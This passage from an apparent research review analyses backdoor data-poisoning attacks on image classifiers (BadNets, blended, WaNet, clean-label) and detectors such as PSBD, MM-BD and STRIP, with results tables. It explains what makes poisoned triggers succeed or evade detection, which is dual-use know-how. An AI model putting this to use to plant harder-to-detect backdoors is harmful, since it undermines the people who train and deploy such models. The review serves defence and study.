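The two results for WaNet are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose three runs with dropout give a warped image target probabilities of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.60. The standard deviation is 0.16, but the prediction never changes. Now suppose the runs give a clean image of a cat target probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96. The standard deviation is below 0.01, although dropout has changed the prediction from "cat" to the target class. Uncertainty in this sense is the spread across the dropout runs, and it doesn't depend on what the network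 predicted without dropout.

The detector they built compares the two conditions directly. If c is the class predicted without dropout and P_c its probability, the score is

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − average of P_c(x) over k runs with dropout.

Poisoned samples should have low scores, so the detector flags an image whose score is below the 25th percentile of the scores for clean validation images. It flagged these shares of the poisoned samples:

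| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | Tiny ImageNet, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Blended overlay | 100% | 89.9% | 91.9% |
| WaNet (warping) | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 99.2% | 100% | 83.9% |

In these settings the detector also flagged 4% to 18% of clean training images. The results show that triggered predictions are stable in all four families, but not that they are unusually confident, because low initial confidence can also produce a low score. For example, an image that starts at a probability of 0.4 cannot lose more than 0.4.

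### The neuron-bias explanation

Li and colleagues attribute these results to "neuron bias". In their account, training biases some paths through the network towards the features of particular classes, and a backdoor creates an especially strong path to the target class. Dropout removes many of the details that identify a clean image, so this path dominates and the network predicts the target class. A triggered image keeps its prediction because the trigger's path is strong enough to work despite dropout.

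A toy calculation shows why a simple trigger might survive dropout better than a complex object. Suppose that recognising a cat requires four features, recognising the trigger requires one, and each feature independently survives dropout in 30% of runs. The trigger is then recognisable in 30% of runs, but the cat in fewer than 1%. Even 30% is far below the near-perfect stability that the researchers observed, so the network must either represent the trigger redundantly or predict the target class even when the trigger is lost.

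As evidence, they compared the last convolutional layer's feature maps for one image with and without the BadNets trigger. The two sets of maps differed greatly without dropout and became almost identical with it. WaNet gave a similar result. This fits the idea that clean and triggered images end up on the same path, but the comparison does not identify the biased neurons or show that removing them would stop the drift. It also counts two activations as matching if they differ by at most 1, which may be too loose, since the colour scale in the supplement's plots runs from 0 to 1.

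Class frequency is a simpler explanation for the drift, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Relabelling 10% of CIFAR-10 gives the target class about a fifth of all training labels, more than twice the share of any other class, and a network left with little evidence about an image should favour the most common label. However, clean images also drifted to the target class under a clean-label attack, which adds no labels to that class.

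Dropout also shifts predictions toward particular classes in networks without a backdoor. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, about 60% of the training images whose predictions changed under dropout moved to the same class, and images with a trigger behaved like the rest. Poisoning seems to change which class this is. If it is the target class, a triggered image will keep its prediction even if dropout removes every trace of the trigger.

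On Tiny ImageNet, clean images drifted mainly to classes other than the target, but predictions for triggered images still hardly changed. The fallback class cannot explain this stability, so the trigger's own signal must have survived. This result supports the claim that backdoor features are robust but weakens the claim that the backdoor determines where clean images go. Li and colleagues suspect that the favoured paths were less distinct because the network generalised less well on this harder dataset.

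The drift also varied between attacks and was weak for ISSBA. VGG-16 gave results similar to ResNet-18's. The researchers acknowledge that the account has little theoretical support and leave vision transformers and larger datasets to future work.

### Clean-label attacks

Clean-label attacks are the hard case for every explanation, because the image's own content already supports the label, so the trigger never has to override another class during training. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this difficulty for images, and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes it for text.

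At test time, however, the trigger has to override another class. Suppose the shape of a stamped 5 gives "5" a margin of 5 during training. The network's error on that image is only 0.057, so training on it does little to increase the trigger's weight. The shape of a stamped 1 may give "1" a margin of 8, and nothing in training has made the trigger's contribution exceed 8. We therefore expect clean-label triggers to fail more often, and their margins to vary more when they succeed.

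The trigger competes with the target class's genuine features as a predictor of the label. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) uses this to explain why relabelling works better. Because relabelled images look unlike the target class, the network can't rely on their existing features and favours the trigger instead. Randomly chosen images of the target class resemble their clean neighbours, so the attacker needs many more of them. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) also had to poison more samples for an effective attack when they left out the alterations that make an image's content harder to use. *Checkerboard* (2026) still treats this competition as the central obstacle.

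A network can also become too dependent on the trigger. The 2021 survey describes an early clean-label attack after which the network no longer recognised clean images of the target class, because it had learned to predict that class only when the trigger was present.

Zhu, Li and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of attacks that change labels with attacks that don't. They poisoned the same number of images for each version, using WaNet's warp but not its extra training images. In one version they warped images from other classes and changed their labels, and in the other they warped 80% of the target class and kept the labels.

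| Data | Network | Attack success, relabelled | Attack success, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes of ImageNet | VGG-16 | 76.4% | 2.2% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 40.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 people from VGGFace2 | VGG-16 | 71.9% | 14.5% |
| 20 people from VGGFace2 | ResNet-18 | 29.3% | 9.9% |

The trigger and the number of poisoned samples were the same, so the difference must come from which images the attacker chose and how they were labelled. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, increasing the warp strength from 0.5 to 2 raised the clean-label success rate from 1.4% to 60%, but also made the distortion easy to see.

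The competing features are hard to weaken. Adding adversarial noise of up to 16/255 per pixel to every training image should disrupt the features that identify its class, but it reduced VGG-16's accuracy on clean test images only from 86.0% to 76.7%.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured how the maximum margin changes as a clean-label attack gets stronger. They used the attack from Turner's group on CIFAR-10 and trained ten networks at each poisoning rate. The rates must be fractions of the target class, because that class makes up only 10% of the training set.

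| Share of the target class poisoned | Attack success | Backdoors detected by MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

Successful clean-label attacks therefore come with an outlying margin, as attacks that relabel samples often do. At the lowest poisoning rate, the backdoor barely worked, and a single detection is no more than MM-BD's usual false-alarm rate would produce. The middle rows are imprecise, since 8 detections out of 10 are compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. The table also cannot separate the effect of a higher success rate from that of more poisoned samples.

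Confidence measurements have a different weakness. Wang, Yao and colleagues found higher confidence on poisoned samples in both of their clean-label attacks, but in those samples the content and the trigger support the same class. The result suggests that the trigger adds to the evidence, but it does not show how confident the network is when the trigger must outweigh content from another class. PSBD's clean-label results have the same limitation, because its main tests use training samples.

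### Effects of the experimental set-up

Differences between attack families may come from how researchers set up the attacks. The most obvious difference in setup is the number of poisoned samples. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) poisons 80% of the target class in its clean-label attacks but 5% of the images from other classes in its relabelling attacks. On the standard CIFAR-10 training set, that is 4,000 images against 2,250. If both kinds of attack had the same success rate at these settings, the network would still be learning one trigger much more easily than the other.

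Trigger strength matters as well, both in training and at test time. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied the two separately for several triggers. Their measure of strength was opacity for patches and overlays, amplitude for stripes and the amount of distortion for warps. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned:

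| Trigger | Strong in training and test | Strong in training, half strength in test | Half strength in training, strong in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 99.98% | 46.49% | 100% |
| Blended cartoon | 99.89% | 14.42% | 99.99% |
| Stripes | 96.52% | 19.77% | 96.51% |
| WaNet warp | 99.83% | 65.25% | 99.95% |

(A failed attack scores about 10% here, apparently because the test includes stamped images of the target class.)

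The linear model predicts this asymmetry. Suppose the trigger contributes 2τ after training. At half strength it contributes τ, which only cancels the source class's lead. At twice the strength it contributes 4τ, and the target class leads by 3τ instead of τ. For τ = 4 and ten classes with equal losing logits, this doubling raises the confidence from 0.86 to 0.99994. A network that learned a weak trigger may therefore be more confident on strong test triggers than one that learned the strong trigger.

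Lin and colleagues recorded success rates, which don't test this prediction about confidence. But they also found that the activations of neurons involved in the backdoor moved further from their clean values as the test trigger got stronger, and that these activations were less distinct in networks trained on stronger triggers. Both findings fit the linear model. However, the pattern has exceptions. On larger images, networks trained on small patches often failed to respond to much bigger ones, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the small overlap between the two.

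STRIP's results can also depend on whether it is applied to training or test images, and on whether the network was trained with augmentation. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found STRIP no better than guessing at recognising test images with a blended overlay. Li, Chen and colleagues report that it flagged 99.3% of the poisoned training samples for such an attack and 11.8% of the clean ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.87. Their network had already fitted those samples, and they had trained it without augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, where they did use augmentation, STRIP flagged only 24.9% of the blended samples. Because the dataset also changed, this comparison does not show whether augmentation caused the drop. STRIP performed badly against WaNet in both studies.

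In the PSBD experiments, WaNet's training set also contained two extra images for every poisoned sample. Li and colleagues describe these extra images as carrying the trigger with their correct labels. If their warp was exactly the same as in the poisoned samples, only a third of the warped images had the target label, and a network that hadn't memorised examples should have favoured the true class. But the attack succeeded on 95.5% of test images, so the network could evidently distinguish the poisoned samples from the extra images, presumably because the extra warps were perturbed as in the original method. The high uncertainty on WaNet samples may therefore come from these near-copies with other labels rather than from warping itself. Training the same network with and without the extra images would test this.

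The choice of network affects clean-label attacks in particular. Zhu, Li and colleagues used a VGG-16 to alter the images for a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 87.0% of test images when the victim trained a VGG-16, but only 65.8% when the victim trained a ResNet-18.

A fair comparison of triggers would hold everything else as constant as possible. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) constructs suitable networks for a different purpose. Each backdoored network has a clean twin with the same architecture, training settings and random seed, so the two differ only in the poisoned data. For CIFAR-10, there are 200 such ResNet-18 networks for each of three triggers: an opaque 3×3 patch, the same patch at 20% opacity, and WaNet's warp. Poisoning rates range from 5% to 50%. Comparing these networks' logits on triggered test images, at matched poisoning and success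 rates, would isolate the trigger's effect much better than existing comparisons do.

Attackers can also design backdoors to suppress a particular signal, so regularities among standard attacks may not hold for them.

The table lists the evidence for each family by the quantity measured. A dash marks a missing measurement.

| Family | Confidence | Maximum margin | Stability | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
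| Patch | Slightly higher on poisoned than on clean training samples | Often an outlier, but not in all studies | High in most tests | Margins on triggered and clean test images compared |
| Blended | Near-certain on poisoned training samples | Often an outlier for small faint patches; — for image-wide overlays | High under dropout and network scaling, mixed when images are blended | Confidence on test images |
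| Warping | — for a direct comparison with clean images | Outlier in 10 of 10 WaNet networks | Class stable under dropout and network scaling, but confidence can vary as much as on clean images | Effect of the extra training images |
| Clean-label | Higher on poisoned samples, all from the target class | Outlier more often as attack success rises | High under dropout for training samples | Confidence on triggered images of other classes |
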